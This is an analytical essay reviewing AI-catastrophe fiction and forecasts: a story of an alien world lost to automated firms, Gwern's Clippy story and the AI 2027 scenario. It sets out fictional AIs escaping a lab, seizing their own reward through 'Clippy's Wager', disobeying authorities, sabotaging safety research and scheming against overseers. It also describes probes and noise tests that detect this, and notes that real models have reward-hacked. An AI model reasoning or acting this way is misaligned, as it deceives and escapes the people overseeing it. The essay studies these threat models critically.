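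That would have been slow, but another rover finds a cave with huge symbols scratched into the rock around it. Inside are a skeleton and a cabinet of disks. Somebody designed the disks for strangers, starting with pictures that explain how to read them, and the scouts soon have a vocabulary of about 8,000 words. The leaflet turns out to be nearly worthless. Charlie uses the new dictionary to read one of the messages from the cable, a polite email about forms for ordering furniture. The dictionary makes sense of messages that the dead man never chose, which is a useful check on the archive.

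The last item on the disks is a video history of the planet. When it ends, Alice says she doesn't think they will find anything, and they leave. She may be giving up too early. The planet has ships with fusion reactors and an astonishing amount of computing power, and its data is unencrypted. The video shows how the people died, which has no bearing on whether their science could stop the Blight. If a one in 10,000 chance justified crossing interstellar space, it would also justify staying a few more months to read the data.

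### Rich on paper

The second half of the video consists of headlines. AI takes over routine writing, then office jobs, then the running of companies. Boards replace their managers because automated firms earn two and a half times the usual return on investment. Growth reaches 21% a year in countries with advanced AI. A government orders a raid on a company, but the government's largely automated police force doesn't carry it out. Farming companies switch to businesses that make better use of the land, and people starve. Crowds try to block a railway, and the trains run them over without slowing down. In the final clip, a starving man says that on paper he is "rich beyond all imagination", but he has no say in this world and can't find food.

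L took the outline mainly from *What failure looks like*, an essay the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posted on LessWrong in March 2019. Christiano worries about the gap between what people want and what they can measure. Machine learning can try a vast number of strategies and keep those that score well, so it is good at reducing *reported* crime or raising somebody's wealth on paper. Preventing crime, or giving that person real control over resources, is harder to score. For a while people notice the bad measures and fix them. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to work out the fixes themselves, so they hand the repairs to machines, which pursue measures of their own. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano doubts that catastrophe will come from a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise, and there may be no single moment when everyone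 agrees that things have gone wrong.

The disobedient police more closely resemble the second half of the essay, where Christiano considers AI systems that seek influence and behave well while that is the best way to get it. In one version, leaders discover one day that nobody carries out their orders, though there has been no open revolt.

L's ending is worse than that of Christiano's slow catastrophe, but smaller in scale. In Christiano's version, humanity spreads through the stars but its values become one weak force among many. L kills everybody and keeps the machines on Earth. Christiano warned that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", and he gave rough numbers when he introduced a later story of the same kind, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In it, he made AI harder to align than he expected, society more competent and the outcome worse,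 each at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile by his estimate. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them being at least that extreme would be between 0.1% and 0.8%. They surely aren't independent, but authors rarely say how far their plots depart from their forecasts.

L's title comes from *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom imagines a society full of economic miracles with no conscious beings to enjoy them. In the video, an expert report finds no sign of human-like consciousness in even the most advanced AIs. Alice and Charlie can't check this finding. If the experts were wrong, the planet is inhabited and its economy may be serving someone.

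### Who buys the toys?

A commenter asked who the customers were, since the people are dead and an AI has no use for a toy or a haircut. The commenter also asked why the shareholders hadn't sold when they saw where the companies were heading, and rejected the idea that they had noticed too late, since readers with no money at stake could already see the danger. The commenter thought the worst likely result was permanent inequality, because language models already understand what people mean by maximising shareholder value and so wouldn't take it to a lethal extreme.

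L called these good questions and agreed his exact scenario was unlikely, but he thought failures of this general type were quite plausible. He didn't think an AI's use of the right words about shareholder value was strong evidence of how it would act; the AIs in his story write sensible emails while they cover the land with factories.

In the video, the automated companies come to trade mostly with each other, which suggests part of an answer to who their customers would be. That could work for a long time. A steelmaker buys trucks, a truck company buys steel, and if both put all their earnings into expansion, output grows without any person consuming anything. Shareholders couldn't stop this by selling their shares, because the company would carry on under its new owners. They would have to act together to change what the companies do, at a time when profits were excellent. Christiano expects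 that their advisers would by then be manipulating them.

The toys are harder to defend. Unlike a truck, which helps a steelmaker produce more steel, a plush animal doesn't help a machine produce anything. A company that kept buying toys would lose ground to one that didn't, and the toy factories should eventually close. They might survive if some machine had a sales target that nobody was left to revise. L seems to accept that his scenario depends on luck. He wrote that his AIs pursue their measures just far enough to drive humans extinct, but not so far that nothing recognisably human remains. He presumably chose this narrow range because rows of toys with nobody to play with them are sadder than rows of steel mills.

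### One disaster that shows and one that doesn't

L's two disasters fall on opposite sides of a debate about whether AI could be the Great Filter. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) reports that Michael Garrett, the astronomer who led the update of the rules on alien signals, thinks it could. He suggests that almost all technical civilisations may collapse through AI before they settle a second planet, leaving them detectable for only 100 to 200 years. The article's objection is that this doesn't explain the absence of their machines. Garrett himself says that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy.

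*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a LessWrong post, turns this into a general argument. (UFAI, or "unfriendly AI", is AI with goals that are bad for people.) It starts from Hanson's aside that the disaster ahead of us can't be a hostile superintelligence "because that should be visible". So the more confident people are that the filter lies ahead of us, the less they should blame it on an expanding AI. The post doesn't claim to show that AI is safe, and intelligent life could be so rare that we are the first to face the problem.

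The Blight is a visible kind of disaster, and it spreads so slowly that a civilisation 100,000 light-years away would have 200,000 years' warning. A commenter on the post noted that an AI expanding at 99.9% of light speed would give only about 100 years, so a young civilisation would hardly ever see one coming. Someone replied that this doesn't solve the puzzle, because if such expansions were common, they would have taken most of the habitable space long ago, and few civilisations would arise as late as ours under an empty sky.

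L's factories are an AI that stays on its home planet. The Earth scientist Craig Walton finds this idea contrived in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, a response to the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio, who suggested in 2024 that machines need not be expansionist because natural selection won't shape them. Walton thinks it would be odd for an AI to wipe out its makers and then stay on one planet. He also expects natural selection to act on machines, because copies separated by light-years can't stay identical. He thinks it more reasonable that such AIs destroy themselves as well as their makers, or that nobody in our galaxy has reached this point before us.

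L has a fair answer to the first objection, since nobody on his Earth builds an AI that sets out to kill people. The farming companies let people starve because something else pays better, so there is no drive to kill that should have continued into space. But the companies do want to grow, and most of the metal and energy is in space. If energy use rose by 21% a year from today's level, in about 50 years it would match all the sunlight that reaches Earth. L told a reviewer he had assumed that technical progress stopped on this planet, because otherwise the planet would have become much weirder and its technology would eventually have spread to space. His AIs also have no goals beyond Earth, and no single one is in charge. One reader wished that Alice and Charlie had worked out why the disaster never left its own system, but L had simply decided that it wouldn't.

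One planet could turn out that way, but a Great Filter has to stop nearly all of them, as Bostrom (2008) points out in *Where Are They?*. Asteroid strikes are a poor candidate because some civilisations would escape them, and a collapse that delays expansion by a thousand years is "a sneeze" on this timescale. He also considers staying at home a weak explanation, because a civilisation might change its mind after 50,000 years, and a single expansionist one could fill the galaxy. The scouts know of two dead civilisations, and one of them produced the Blight.

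The astronomer Sergei Popov argued in 2026 that a rational AI would decline to build a galactic empire, because the usual motives for one are prestige and romance. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, replies that it might still want backups. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what a large power station produces in half a day. If even a few civilisations valued their own survival, they would send some. Ivliev thinks these probes would be small, mostly dormant and hard to spot, which weakens the claim that any expanding AI would be visible. This argument applies less well to the Blight, or to anything else that wants a star's whole output. Ivliev still prefers the explanation that the silence exists because no old civilisation near us got this far.

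*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) describes people disappearing through falling birth rates, which L's video also mentions. Dougan calculates that if women eventually average 1.35 children each, fewer than 10,000 people will be left soon after the year 3000. Dougan argues that the machines will then stop too, because they are tools and will never become conscious. L's factories are a good counterexample to that last step. A factory can keep running whether or not anything on the planet is conscious, as long as other machines supply its power, parts and instructions.

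### Why Bostrom hoped for a dead Mars

Bostrom's essay explains why he hoped probes would find no trace of life on Mars. We can infer little from our own existence about how common intelligence is, but a second, independent case of life would be evidence. Fossil bacteria on Mars would suggest that the filter comes after the origin of life. Fossils of something like a small mammal would be much worse, because they would rule out most of the remaining points in our past where the filter could be.

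Finding a dead civilisation would be worse still. Suppose astronomers are 99% sure that the filter comes early, so that only one planet in a billion produces a civilisation. If it comes late, one in a thousand does. They search a planet and find ruins. Ruins are a million times more likely if the filter comes late, so the odds move from 99 to 1 against a late filter to about 10,000 to 1 in favour. These numbers are invented, but only very different ones would make the ruins good news.

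Alice and Charlie already understood much of this, because the Blight came from a planet with signs of intelligence. In the cave, they learn that a second people had reached about the same stage and also died.

Bostrom still wanted the Mars missions to go ahead, because finding fossils doesn't create a filter, and people who know about one can try to get past it. The scouts' discovery could help their own people in the same way. They have no weapon to take home, but they have a detailed account of how a rich civilisation lost control of its economy, which their people could use if they survive the Blight.

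### Making a slow catastrophe imaginable

In a later review of his own story, L wrote that rationalists had produced surprisingly few concrete stories about realistic AI catastrophes, and that the exceptions, including one by Gwern Branwen, were about sudden takeovers. Much of the danger that people around him expect comes from slow failures, but a plot in which many firms follow local incentives until everyone loses control sounds dull. He thought people find it very hard to grasp and care about a future without a vivid description, and he hoped that a few good examples would replace the endless comparisons with *The Terminator*. He said it was unclear whether his own story had worked.

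One reader said that even a non-technical mother would understand the story. Another had shown it to left-leaning people who don't believe that AI could be powerful, and reported that it worked better than most alternatives but still often failed. A few of them gave up at a joke about cryptocurrency or at the word "idiots". Others read as far as the planet's history and objected that nobody could automate the authorities. The reader who had shown them the story blamed its pace, because L spends a long time on how the scouts find the planet and very little on how basic AI came to replace people.

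L was more careful with the physics than with the headlines. He writes that the Blight advances 40 billion kilometres in five days. Light covers about 130 billion in that time, so the Blight is moving at 31% of light speed, close to the third he gave it. When Alice counts to three to calm herself, she thinks that it has come another 300,000 kilometres, which is also right. L made a small mistake with the satellites. Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, where there is no air to bring them down, so Charlie should have found some. The headlines have no dates, and only a few come between chief executives using AI to write emails and boards replacing their whole management with it.

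The sceptics thought L's AI worked too well too soon, compared with the AI they had used themselves. They did not object to the speed of the Blight. The reader suggested showing people struggling to make the robots work at all, while companies installed them everywhere anyway. That would make the story longer, and L already thought he should have shortened it.

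## Gwern's Clippy story and the use of real research papers

L's sceptical readers gave up on his story at the headlines because he put so few steps between today's AI and an economy nobody controls. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about machine learning, by contrast linked so many of the steps in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) to research papers that some readers complained they couldn't check them all.

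Gwern wanted to help people imagine a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from ordinary AI to one that can overpower everybody, based only on the kinds of neural network and effects of scale already known in 2022. People disagreed at the time about how fast takeoff would be. MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, summarises a debate from late 2021 in which Paul Christiano argued that people essentially had the technology for human-level AI already and would scale it up gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky argued that nobody yet knew how to build such an AI and that it would take people by surprise. Gwern combines the two positions in his story, where the researchers have all the ingredients, as Christiano thought, but the result still surprises them, as Yudkowsky expected.

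### One night's experiment

A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a program named HQU because a reviewer wants error bars on his paper, and then he goes out drinking. HQU is an evolutionary search that generates programs, tries them on a huge range of games and tasks, and keeps the ones that score best. After an earlier accident with an AI, governments agreed that companies must report any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a day's work for a computer doing a quadrillion operations a second), give a month's notice, and get an ethics board's approval. The researcher's run is smaller, so nobody has to review it.

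Overnight, one lucky variant becomes far more capable than the rest and starts to think of itself as an agent in a world. It reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy, which wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and wonders whether it is Clippy. It copies itself out of the company's computers, raises money, spreads to about a billion devices and trains a much stronger successor. Within a month it has wiped out humanity. The chapters headed "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century" are blank.

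The only system that notices in time is LevAIthan, a government AI. Its designers built it from many weak models that have to communicate in language people can read, which makes it easy to audit but very slow. When it reports, its summary is "push the big red button now, you monkeys". The managers have no authority to push buttons, so they run LevAIthan again to rule out a false alarm, and Clippy destroys it during the second run. A second run is a sensible test when delay does no harm, but this one uses up the time in which the warning could have helped. Gwern never mentions how much damage the button would do or how many false alarms LevAIthan has raised, so readers can't tell whether the managers were wrong to check, given what they knew at the time.

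### Links that appear at the end

In the LessWrong thread on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Gwern asked whether to print the story twice, first without references and then with them. He says he wanted to "defamiliarize the 2022 state of machine learning", making it look strange again to people who had got used to it, and he worried that this would not work if readers saw the links from the start. He hoped people would dismiss the story as "super fake and made up technobabble" on a first reading, then click on a phrase on the second, find a real paper, and start to wonder about the rest. One reader guessed that ten people would skim for every one who read it twice.

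Gwern solved this by hiding the links. A reader who opens the page sees a plain science fiction story, and the links appear only when the reader reaches the end or hovers over a phrase. Some of the oddest phrases are the best documented. One possible cause of HQU's breakthrough is a "mercurial core", which is what engineers call a part of a processor that occasionally gets a sum wrong without reporting an error. The story also mentions a program that taught itself, in less than a day, to play Go better than any human, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did.

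Citing real papers works well against the mistake of assuming that something is impossible because it sounds made up. But it can also encourage the reverse mistake, because a reader who checks three phrases and finds three papers may come to trust the plot that connects them, even though none of the papers is about that plot.

### "What if HQU were Clippy?"

HQU first puts the probability that it is Clippy at about 0.001%, because the web page is only fiction. It then imagines the end of Clippy's story, where Clippy controls the computers that calculate its reward and can set that reward as high as it likes. HQU knows its makers don't want this and doesn't care. Even a tiny chance of such a large reward has an enormous expected value, so HQU starts to lean towards doing what Clippy would do.

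One reader proposed calling this "Clippy's Wager", after Pascal's wager. Let *p* be the probability that HQU is Clippy, *R* the reward if it is and takes over, and *r* the reward for doing its tasks as usual. If a failed attempt earns nothing, HQU should try when

p × R > r

At 0.001%, *R* has to be more than 100,000 times *r*. At 0.1%, which HQU reaches a few hours later, 1,000 times is enough.

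Some of Gwern's readers saw the same problem with rival AIs that Pascal's wager has with rival gods. One posted a long comment, apparently meant for any AI that might later train on the page, jokingly arguing that such an AI is much more likely to be CelestAI than Clippy. CelestAI is an AI from *My Little Pony* fan fiction that satisfies human values through friendship and ponies. Another reader argued seriously that HQU must also have read about well-behaved AIs, so it could just as easily conclude that it is one of those. This reader added that it would make sense for HQU to try good behaviour first, because it could still take over later if it found out that it was Clippy.

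Someone replied that HQU compares only scores, and stories about friendly AIs don't offer a higher one. That answers the first half of the objection. The second half is about the value of waiting, but HQU has a reason not to wait because the experiment will finish the next afternoon. If it could count on running for years, it would do better to wait.

HQU also makes a mistake about evidence. It notices that it has begun to act like Clippy, takes this as a sign that it is Clippy, and raises the probability, which makes it act more like Clippy. But if the wager would tempt any system in HQU's position, HQU is equally likely to act this way whether or not it is Clippy, so its behavior is not evidence. In the story, the probability climbs by "1 log odds" an hour, which, with natural logarithms, takes it from 0.1% to 50% in about seven hours. Much of the rise comes from HQU observing its own gambling.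 Perhaps "Clippy" is just HQU's name for any system that seizes its own reward. In that case HQU makes no mistake, but it also has nothing to find out, because it becomes Clippy by deciding to act like it.

### The same reasoning, twice more

Clippy reasons this way again after it escapes. It doesn't know whether anyone has noticed. Lying low for years would be more likely to succeed than rushing if nobody has, but it would be fatal if somebody has. Clippy feels sure that it is safe, but it isn't completely certain "and the rewards are enormous", so it rushes. Gwern calls this the biggest mistake Clippy ever makes, though arguably an unavoidable one.

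It looks quite avoidable. If *u* is the chance that somebody has noticed, *s* the chance that patience succeeds when nobody has, and *f* the chance that haste succeeds, then haste is better only when

f > (1 − u) × s

Both plans lead to the same reward, so its size isn't in the formula. If *u* is 1% and *s* is 95%, haste has to succeed more than 94% of the time. Clippy's argument would be stronger if the delay itself greatly reduced the reward, but a few decades are a tiny part of a future that it expects to last forever.

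At the end, Clippy thinks the sky is silent because nobody else is out there. It can't be certain of that either, "and the rewards are astronomical", so it launches the world's remaining missiles. By the third time this reasoning appears, Gwern seems to be making fun of the habit of settling every question with a large number, which also got Luthor into trouble.

### Would a trained model bet?

One reader doubted that HQU would have learned to maximise expected reward. Training strengthens actions that were rewarded in the past, the reader argued, and HQU had never been rewarded for taking over the world, so it would not have learned to pursue that goal.

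The objection is strong against a system that only repeats what has worked, but HQU also imagines possible futures and estimates the reward in each, much as a chess program evaluates possible positions. A chess program will play a move it has never played before if it rates the resulting position highly, and HQU could choose a takeover in the same way. To do so, it would need to accurately estimate the reward for conquering the world, when its only information on the subject comes from stories. A predictor trained on games and web pages could estimate almost any reward, including zero.

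The answer also depends on how large a reward can be. Suppose the maximum reward per round of training is 1, and HQU already averages 0.9. Perfect scores for ever are then worth only about 1.11 times as much as ordinary work for ever, so the wager is worth taking only if *p* is above 90%. If HQU expects just one more round of ordinary work, the wager looks better, because taking over could also win it extra rounds. But developers often make a system count later rewards for less. If each round counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless run of perfect scores is worth 100 in total, and *p* still has to be above 0.9%, so HQU should go back to work if *p* is 0.001%.

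Gwern avoids this by letting Clippy raise the limit. One reader then asked why Clippy would need the world at all if it could set its reward to infinity and stop. Someone suggested that its number format might not include infinity. The first reader replied that the usual format for decimals includes it, but a fixed-size whole number eventually overflows and can turn negative, so Clippy might ruin its own reward by raising it too far. Another reader pointed out that if every plan has some chance of leading to an infinite reward, every plan is equally good, and Clippy may as well do nothing.

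Gwern could have left out the question of identity. On one reader's interpretation, HQU reads about a machine in its situation that gained by seizing power, and copies the plan because it expects to gain too. This is easier to believe and doesn't require a machine that is confused about what it is. Something like the first half has already happened. Real models have found ways to score well without doing the task, and researchers have caught some reasoning about how their behaviour during training would change them. Neither shows that a model would risk everything for one chance in 100,000.

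### Which papers hold up the plot?

The most thorough criticism came from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning who had read many of the papers and still found the story hard to follow. In a comment that also appeared on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, nostalgebraist asked how HQU is built and which references the plot needs. Nostalgebraist treated the references as parts of a structure, but wrote, "I can't make out what that structure is supposed to be."

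Much of this concerns meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. In HQU, an outer process searches for programs, and in an inner process each program learns from its tasks. Gwern's narrator calls evolution about as stupid as a search can be and still work. Researchers normally prefer gradient descent, which works out which way to adjust a network's numbers to reduce its errors. Nostalgebraist wanted to know why anybody in the future would go back to evolution, and how an evolutionary search could have a "critical batch size", the point beyond which averaging over more examples stops helping much. Researchers had worked out that point for gradient descent. Evolution may have an equivalent, but the story doesn't depend on it.

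If HQU is a single run of the inner learner, it would seem to lose its picture of the world at the end of each run and have to build a new one. In the version on Gwern's site, HQU avoids this by continually updating itself and passing its final state on to the next run. But nostalgebraist also asked why slightly simpler systems haven't already taken over, if computers can handle vast numbers of these runs. That is harder to answer, and a shortage of earlier warnings was also a weakness of *That Alien Message*.

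The clearest example is "grokking". In some experiments, a small network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets those right as well. In the story, HQU groks a set of tasks at three in the morning. nostalgebraist objected that any sudden improvement would have served the plot, which doesn't depend on HQU having memorised the answers first. HQU's exotic design is also unnecessary to the plot if a very large ordinary model could have done everything HQU does from that point on.

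Another reader, LGS, thought some links didn't support the sentences they were attached to. Gwern cites MuZero, a game-playing program, for the idea that a network can learn to search through possible moves internally. LGS objected that MuZero's designers programmed the search in by hand. Here nostalgebraist sided with Gwern, because the designers train the network to predict what that search will recommend, so it may learn to do some searching of its own. LGS answered that "may" isn't evidence, and offered to concede if MuZero's network could beat people at Go with the search turned off.

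### Documented, coherent, likely

A bolder critic called the links a Gish gallop, the debating trick of making more claims than an opponent has time to refute. Someone objected that a Gish gallop consists of separate arguments for one conclusion, whereas Gwern supports each step of a single argument. That is a fair defence, but it makes a weak step matter more, because the whole argument fails if any step does.

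Readers then argued at length over whether the accusation was "plausible". One reader who had used the word thought the accusation had about a 1% chance of being true. Another, who took "plausible" to mean at least 10%, was astonished. People who call Gwern's story plausible may disagree just as widely without noticing, and they may also be judging it by different standards.

| Standard | What would meet it | How the story does |
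|---|---|---|
| Each part is documented | A paper or a real event behind each step | Mostly well, with some loose citations |
| The parts fit together | One design that could do everything HQU does | Doubtful |
| The whole is likely | A probability for the full sequence | Gwern doesn't give one |

Evolutionary search and critical batch sizes both appear in the research literature, but a system that combines them may still make no sense. Even a coherent design may be unlikely. A paper shows that something happened at least once under experimental conditions, while the plot depends on it happening in HQU, on one particular night, after everything else has gone wrong.

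Gwern offers six possible causes for HQU's breakthrough, among them a missing line of code, a faulty processor core and plain luck, whereas Yudkowsky had argued that novelists have to pick a single outcome. Having several possible causes makes the breakthrough more likely. If each had an independent 2% chance of happening, there would be an 11% chance of at least one. Repeated runs also raise the odds, since a breakthrough that happens in one run out of 10,000 has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 10,000 runs. The luck that HQU needs is therefore less of a problem than it looks, and a bigger problem is that Gwern narrates only one version of the later steps.

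Gwern's replies to other critics were mostly about whether a step in the story was possible. A cryptography researcher objected to the flaw that Clippy exploits to steal money from a new cryptocurrency. The flaw requires the currency's proofs to use floating-point numbers, and the researcher said nobody does this because it could lengthen a proof from a second to minutes or hours. Gwern answered that he had chosen the flaw deliberately, since cryptocurrencies are notorious for blunders, and that the critic hadn't shown this one to be nearly impossible. The researcher knew more about the proofs, but the story needs only one careless company among thousands, and the plot would also work with a different flaw.

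Several readers doubted the ending, on which the whole plot depends. They thought that people would shut down networks and power stations once machines began killing them, and that Clippy would then have to run mines, refineries and factories with whatever robots it had. Gwern replied that they were forgetting the war and plagues Clippy sets off, that governments have struggled to cut off the internet even in a single country, and that computers alone need far less electricity than a whole civilisation. One critic accepted that Clippy could kill everyone but doubted that it could keep itself running afterwards. Gwern's links are least useful here, because no paper describes an industrial economy without people.

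A reader asked whether Gwern meant the passage seriously in which the narrator insists that Clippy doesn't really think and only "fake-plans", then adds that the deaths are real. Gwern said he was mocking people who talk this way about AI. He argued that a machine's lack of real thinking affects its safety only if that lack stops it from doing something.

### How the 2022 assumptions have aged

Gwern's story assumes some technology that did not exist in 2022. HQU runs on the tenth generation of Google's AI chips, when the newest that year was the fourth. The narrator also mentions in passing that researchers have solved continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience without forgetting what came before. *Clippy²*, a post on the forum Scanalyst, took Gwern's description at face value and went too far in reporting that the story assumes no software still to be invented and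 no computing power "not already in hand".

That second assumption has held up poorly. In *Dwarkesh Patel dinner party*, an informal record of a 2025 conversation, a guest who builds products on language models says their lack of continual learning "really bites", and that this work has led the guest to expect human-level AI later than before. Companies still mostly release models in successive fixed versions. A model can take notes and read them later, but HQU goes further by rewriting itself as it works.

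The story's account of HQU's origin also looks wrong so far. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that people are unlikely to get human-level AI by running an automated search that discovers the intelligent algorithm, as evolution discovered the brain. Today's leading models are a partial exception, because gradient descent gives them abilities that nobody programmed. But people chose the type of network and the learning rule, whereas HQU has to reinvent both from random code.

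It is unclear whether language models grok. The software engineer Sean Goedecke discusses a paper which argues that they do, because their test scores rise a little, drop, and then jump, while the amount they have memorised grows smoothly. Goedecke replies that any model may need to memorise some material before it can generalise, so ordinary learning would look much the same. He notes that Gwern is among those who say language models don't grok, and takes this to mean that at least one more giant leap in generalisation is still to come. If that is Gwern's view, he thinks that what happened to HQU overnight hasn't yet happened to real models.

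Gwern was more accurate about what models would be able to do. By late 2026, a single general model can browse the web, write software and work for hours as an agent, and companies give agents live internet access because it makes them more useful. The strongest models can find serious flaws in software without help. Like HQU, they reason at length in words before they act, and they often recognise when somebody is testing them. Governments also adopted rules based on computing power. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a little over twice the limit in the story. HQU's run illustrates the weakness of such rules, because a better method can produce a dangerous system below any fixed threshold.

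So the abilities have held up better than the route to them, roughly as nostalgebraist's criticism would suggest. If the plot never needed evolution or grokking, it loses little when they turn out not to matter. *Hard SF and the Grace of Being Wrong* (2026), an essay credited to Gwern and the language model Claude, notes that confident extrapolations from cutting-edge physics last only decades, and asks how a science fiction novel can age well once its science proves wrong. The same question arose about the machine learning in Gwern's story within four years.

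One reader had asked whether Gwern was worried about giving researchers ideas. In February 2023, Gwern (2023) joked about OpenAI proudly announcing a model inspired by HQU, from "the classic inspirational SF story", and himself replying, "I specifically requested the opposite of this." Gwern set the story in "20XX", so nobody can yet judge it as a whole right or wrong, and he takes less of a risk than writers who give a year for their catastrophes.

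## AI 2027 and other stories offered as forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, before Gwern's story. Unlike Gwern, who never named a year for his catastrophe, Kokotajlo gave every year from 2022 to 2026 its own heading. He offered the story as the most realistic future he could write in that much detail.

Kokotajlo wrote about 2022 first, treated that year as settled, then asked what would happen in 2023. He thought most authors begin with an ending and arrange events to reach it, much as Yudkowsky had worked backwards from his baby-eating aliens. He liked Christiano's stories of slow catastrophe but noticed they had no dates, durations or numbers. He also quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted somebody to write down world GDP for every year until an intelligence explosion, the point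 at which AI starts improving AI very fast. Shlegeris said he couldn't write even one consistent version unless the takeoff was ridiculously fast.

In the story, people in 2022 pay to talk to chatbots that are fun but erratic. By 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. In 2024 the United States and China fight over chips, and political campaigns use AI to write messages that change people's minds. In 2025 developers lose interest in making models bigger and instead let them run for longer in "bureaucracies", Kokotajlo's word for systems in which many calls to a model divide a task. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026.

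### Marking the story

A reader's assessment, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), broke the first three years into 35 predictions and marked each one.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The assessor spent about an hour scoring the predictions, mostly by intuition, so someone else might reach a different total. The scores fall for later years, and the assessor thought the technical predictions did better than the social ones. Isaac Asimov's predictions had scored much lower on the same scale, but he was looking 36 years ahead on average.

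In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through Kokotajlo's wrong predictions with him. Kokotajlo had expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but nearly all of them were late. He had expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into territories, including a conservative Christian one with its own email and payment systems, and he told Collier that he was probably just wrong about this. He had also expected assistants to play video games with their users, but had not realized that processing the images would be expensive and bring in little money.

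Kokotajlo said he was a bit lucky to get so many of the years right. His story also gets more attention than others from 2021 because its predictions held up, and if enough people write about 2026, somebody will do well by chance. But luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because few others in 2021 predicted that models would improve by writing notes to themselves before answering, which is now standard.

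### From stumbling agents to Agent-4

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, then left and founded the AI Futures Project, which published a longer scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. He wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material to make it more engaging. They again worked forward one period at a time, and when they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started over. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs and decide what each would do next.

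For 2025 and 2026, "AI 2027" mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 its AIs speed up AI research itself, so progress outpaces those trends. It dates the later milestones by estimating how long human researchers would need to get from one to the next, then shortening that time according to how much AI would be helping.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario |
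|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, better than the best human programmer at AI work | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, better at all the thinking AI research requires | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence, much better at every mental task | December 2027 |

The main company in "AI 2027" is the fictional OpenBrain. In early 2026, its AI Agent-1 helps it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI. China's leaders merge the country's AI research into one project, and in February 2027 their spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2. A month later, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast, because it doesn't have enough computing power to test all the copies' ideas.

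Agent-3 also stops reasoning in English. When a model reasons in words, each word or word fragment can carry only about 17 bits to the next step (the base-2 logarithm of a 100,000-word vocabulary). OpenBrain instead lets Agent-3 pass long lists of numbers back to itself, which could carry more than 1,000 times as much information. This improves the model's reasoning but leaves researchers unable to read it.

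In September, Agent-4 becomes better at AI research than any human, and it has the wrong goals. OpenBrain's training mostly rewards success at hard tasks. It also rewards honesty, but when nobody can check an answer, it rewards claims that only look honest just as much as honest ones. Agent-4 comes to care about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4's goals rather than OpenBrain's.

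### The committee's choice

OpenBrain's safety team finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes inside the network also indicate that it often thinks about deception and takeover, though they sometimes give false alarms. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo. In October, with the Chinese project two months behind, a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

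AI 2027 doesn't say how strong the clues are, but invented numbers can show how two weak ones combine. Suppose the committee starts with a 20% belief that Agent-4 is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. If the probe results are three times as likely from a schemer as from an honest model, the odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. If the effect of the noise is eight times as likely from a schemer, they become 6 to 1, or 86%. This assumes that the two clues don't share an innocent cause. The committee also has to weigh what happens if it stops and China's AI is just as dangerous. Readers have an easier time because AI 2027 has already revealed that Agent-4 is scheming.

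In the "race" ending of AI 2027, which was written first, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds Agent-5 to serve its own goals. Agent-5 charms the government and gains control of much of the economy and the armed forces. It then makes a deal with China's AI, which also has the wrong goals, and people mistake the deal for a peace treaty. In 2030, once robots can run the economy, the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

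In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, catches it lying and shuts it down. OpenBrain returns to models that reason in readable English and builds more capable ones from them, while the government gives it other companies' computers to preserve its lead. OpenBrain eventually builds a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. People survive and become rich, but a small committee controls the most powerful technology in history. AI 2027 presents this ending as a way to show how humans might most plausibly stay in control from the same starting point, and warns readers not to treat it as a recommendation.

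### A likely year and a fast story

Many readers took the title as a confident prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and that the others had later medians. He suggested that readers think of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves most of the probability for slower scenarios. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast, expected that milestone to take about three times as long as its co-authors did. In November 2025, the authors added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

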